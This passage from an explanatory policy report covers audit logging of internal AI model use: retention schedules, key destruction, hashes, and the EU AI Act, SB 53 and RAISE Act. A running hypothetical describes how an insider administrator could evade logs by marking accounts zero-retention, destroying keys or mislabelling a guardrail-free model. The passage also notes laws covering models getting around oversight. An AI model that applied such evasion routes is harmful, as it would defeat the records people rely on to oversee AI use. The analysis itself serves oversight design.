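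Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the AI provider agrees not to store their prompts and answers after processing them. The 2025 preservation order exempted customers of OpenAI's programming interface who had these contracts.

These contracts are a good reason not to log customers' conversations, but they don't prevent a developer from logging its own employees' use. The developer has to keep the two kinds of use separate, because if an administrator can mark an account as a zero-retention customer and use a model through it, the text will never reach the log. An alert on every change to an account's retention setting would help, as would a rule that zero retention never applies to guardrail-free models. The developer also still has to measure each customer's use for billing, so an auditor could look for accounts with heavy use and no paying customer.

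### Separate keys, tiers and long-lived hashes

A company can delete one person's data from write-once storage by encrypting each record with a separate key and destroying that key when it has to erase the record. The encrypted record remains, but nobody can read it. A billion 32-byte keys take up only 32 gigabytes. Regulators may not always accept the destruction of a key as erasure, especially if somebody might have kept a copy.

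Separate keys also make it harder to notice when one is destroyed. The administrator could destroy only the keys for the night of 1 January, and the loss would look like the result of an ordinary privacy request. The company should therefore require a second person, ideally an outsider, to approve each destruction and check that it matches a real request. That person should refuse requests to erase records that are part of an investigation.

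Another compromise is to keep different kinds of data for different periods. The periods in this example are invented. The last column is for a case in which a whistleblower mentions the run in March 2028, about 14 months after it took place.

| Data | Kept for | What an auditor could learn in March 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text of conversations with approved models | 180 days | Nothing |
| Text of conversations with guardrail-free models | 5 years | What the administrator asked and what the model answered |
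| Who used which model, when and for how long | 3 years | That the administrator used a guardrail-free model for three hours |
| Hashes of all entries | 10 years | Whether a surviving copy of an entry is genuine |

This schedule protects most employees' privacy fairly well and keeps the riskiest conversations for years, but it loses the text of any misuse on ordinary models that nobody notices within six months. It also depends on accurate labels. If the administrator made the software record the run under an approved model's name, the text would expire after 180 days. The retention period should therefore depend on an independent measurement, such as an attested hash of the weights, and a reviewer should be able to extend the period for a session they have doubts about.

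Keeping supporting records for too short a time also causes problems. In February 2026, a fault at OpenAI left entries missing from some customers' audit logs. Engineers fixed the fault on 19 February and tried to reconstruct the entries. OpenAI could recover only part of the data, because Microsoft's Azure had no detailed record of changes to the database and OpenAI's own systems had not kept all the past changes. A company should keep supporting records for as long as it may need to repair or check the log.

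Hashes are the easiest data to keep for a long time, but they are useful only alongside the text. If the whistleblower had saved a copy of the conversation, a hash from 1 January 2027 could prove that the copy was genuine. Without a copy, the hash shows only that some entry once existed. The company should blind each hash with a random value, as it would in a private transparency log, and weigh privacy against evidence when deciding how long to keep that value. Once the company destroys it, nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess at the text or to authenticate a surviving copy.

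### The EU AI Act

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs, but only for high-risk AI systems. These are systems used for certain sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and systems that serve as safety components in some regulated products.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides differently. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use such systems. According to The National Law Review, EU amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for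 some systems and August 2028 for others.

A developer that used its own AI to screen applicants could fall under these articles, because the act counts supplying a system for one's own use as putting it into service. The night run almost certainly would not, because asking a general-purpose model to plan a fraud is not one of the listed high-risk purposes. The act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

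Article 12 covers which events a system must be able to record, but it does not require that changes to the record be prevented or revealed. A plain text file that any administrator could edit would satisfy its wording if it recorded the right events. One vendor has nevertheless claimed that Article 12 requires tamper-evident logs, in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system.

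The vendor could argue that the article's stated aim is traceability, which an easily falsified log can't provide. A court might accept that argument, or a future technical standard might adopt it. Article 15's security provision requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorized third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. It is of limited help here because an administrator with full rights is authorized and isn't a third party.

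The EU's record-keeping rules for investment firms are much clearer than Article 12 of the AI Act. They require that readers be able to see any correction and what the record contained before it, and that nobody be able to manipulate the record in any other way. The AI Act lets financial institutions keep AI logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. Some firms may therefore have to protect AI logs against alteration, but under financial law rather than Article 12.

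The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, comes closer to covering the night case. Delaney and colleagues point out that its definition of "use" includes use by the developer itself, and that signatories must protect against insider threats. Signatories must also describe to the European AI Office how a model has been used and what security measures protect it. The code requires them to keep documentation about a model for ten years, but this documentation is not a log of what people asked the model. Delaney and colleagues find it less clear whether the act's own duties for general-purpose models extend to internal use.

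### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that covers their approach to catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

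SB 53 doesn't require a log of who used a model or what they asked. It requires developers to address the security of unreleased model weights against modification or theft, including by insiders, but doesn't require the same for logs. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but this retention period doesn't apply to logs.

The law could still protect a log indirectly. Delaney and colleagues explain that the law sets no minimum standard for a developer's plan but requires the developer to follow the plan it publishes. If a company's plan said that it locks the logs of guardrail-free models for five years and gives hashes to an outside custodian, breaking that promise could violate the law. A company can avoid this risk by leaving such promises out of its plan.

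SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because the 15 days begin with discovery, a company that doesn't read its logs may never have to report the incidents recorded in them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Delaney and colleagues describe its text as substantially identical to California's, including the provisions on internal use.

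| Law or code | Does it cover a developer's internal use? | Does it require logs of use? | Retention period for those logs | Protection against alteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Only of high-risk systems | Yes | At least six months | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for signatories | Not explicitly | None | Not specified for logs |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | None | Only what the developer promises |
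| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | None | Only what the developer promises |

The rules that cover the night run don't clearly require a log, and the rule that requires a log doesn't cover the night run.

### A proposal to report on logging

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in April 2026 to fill some of this gap. It sets out what developers should tell regulators about internal use under all three frameworks. For insider threats, a developer would report how it monitors access to its internal models, whether it logs all interactions with them, and whether it checks those logs for unusual patterns. It would also report roughly how many people have each kind of access and how many can use versions with reduced safety filters.

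The answers would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because describing the defenses could help a dishonest insider get around them. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reports can't replace technical safeguards and that the value of the reports depends on how well regulators can assess them. They also cite a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic admits that it has not achieved the security needed to defend against sophisticated insiders.

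The question about logging is a good start, but the guide has no questions about how long a developer keeps the logs or who could alter them. A developer could also truthfully answer that it logs every interaction through its official interface while researchers run copies of the model elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues' general standards would help, since they call for developers to explain omissions and present the strongest counterarguments to their conclusions. A request for a percentage would be harder to evade than a yes-or-no question. Outsiders learned much more from METR and Redwood's estimate of how much agent traffic OpenAI could monitor than they would have from a statement that OpenAI monitors its agents.
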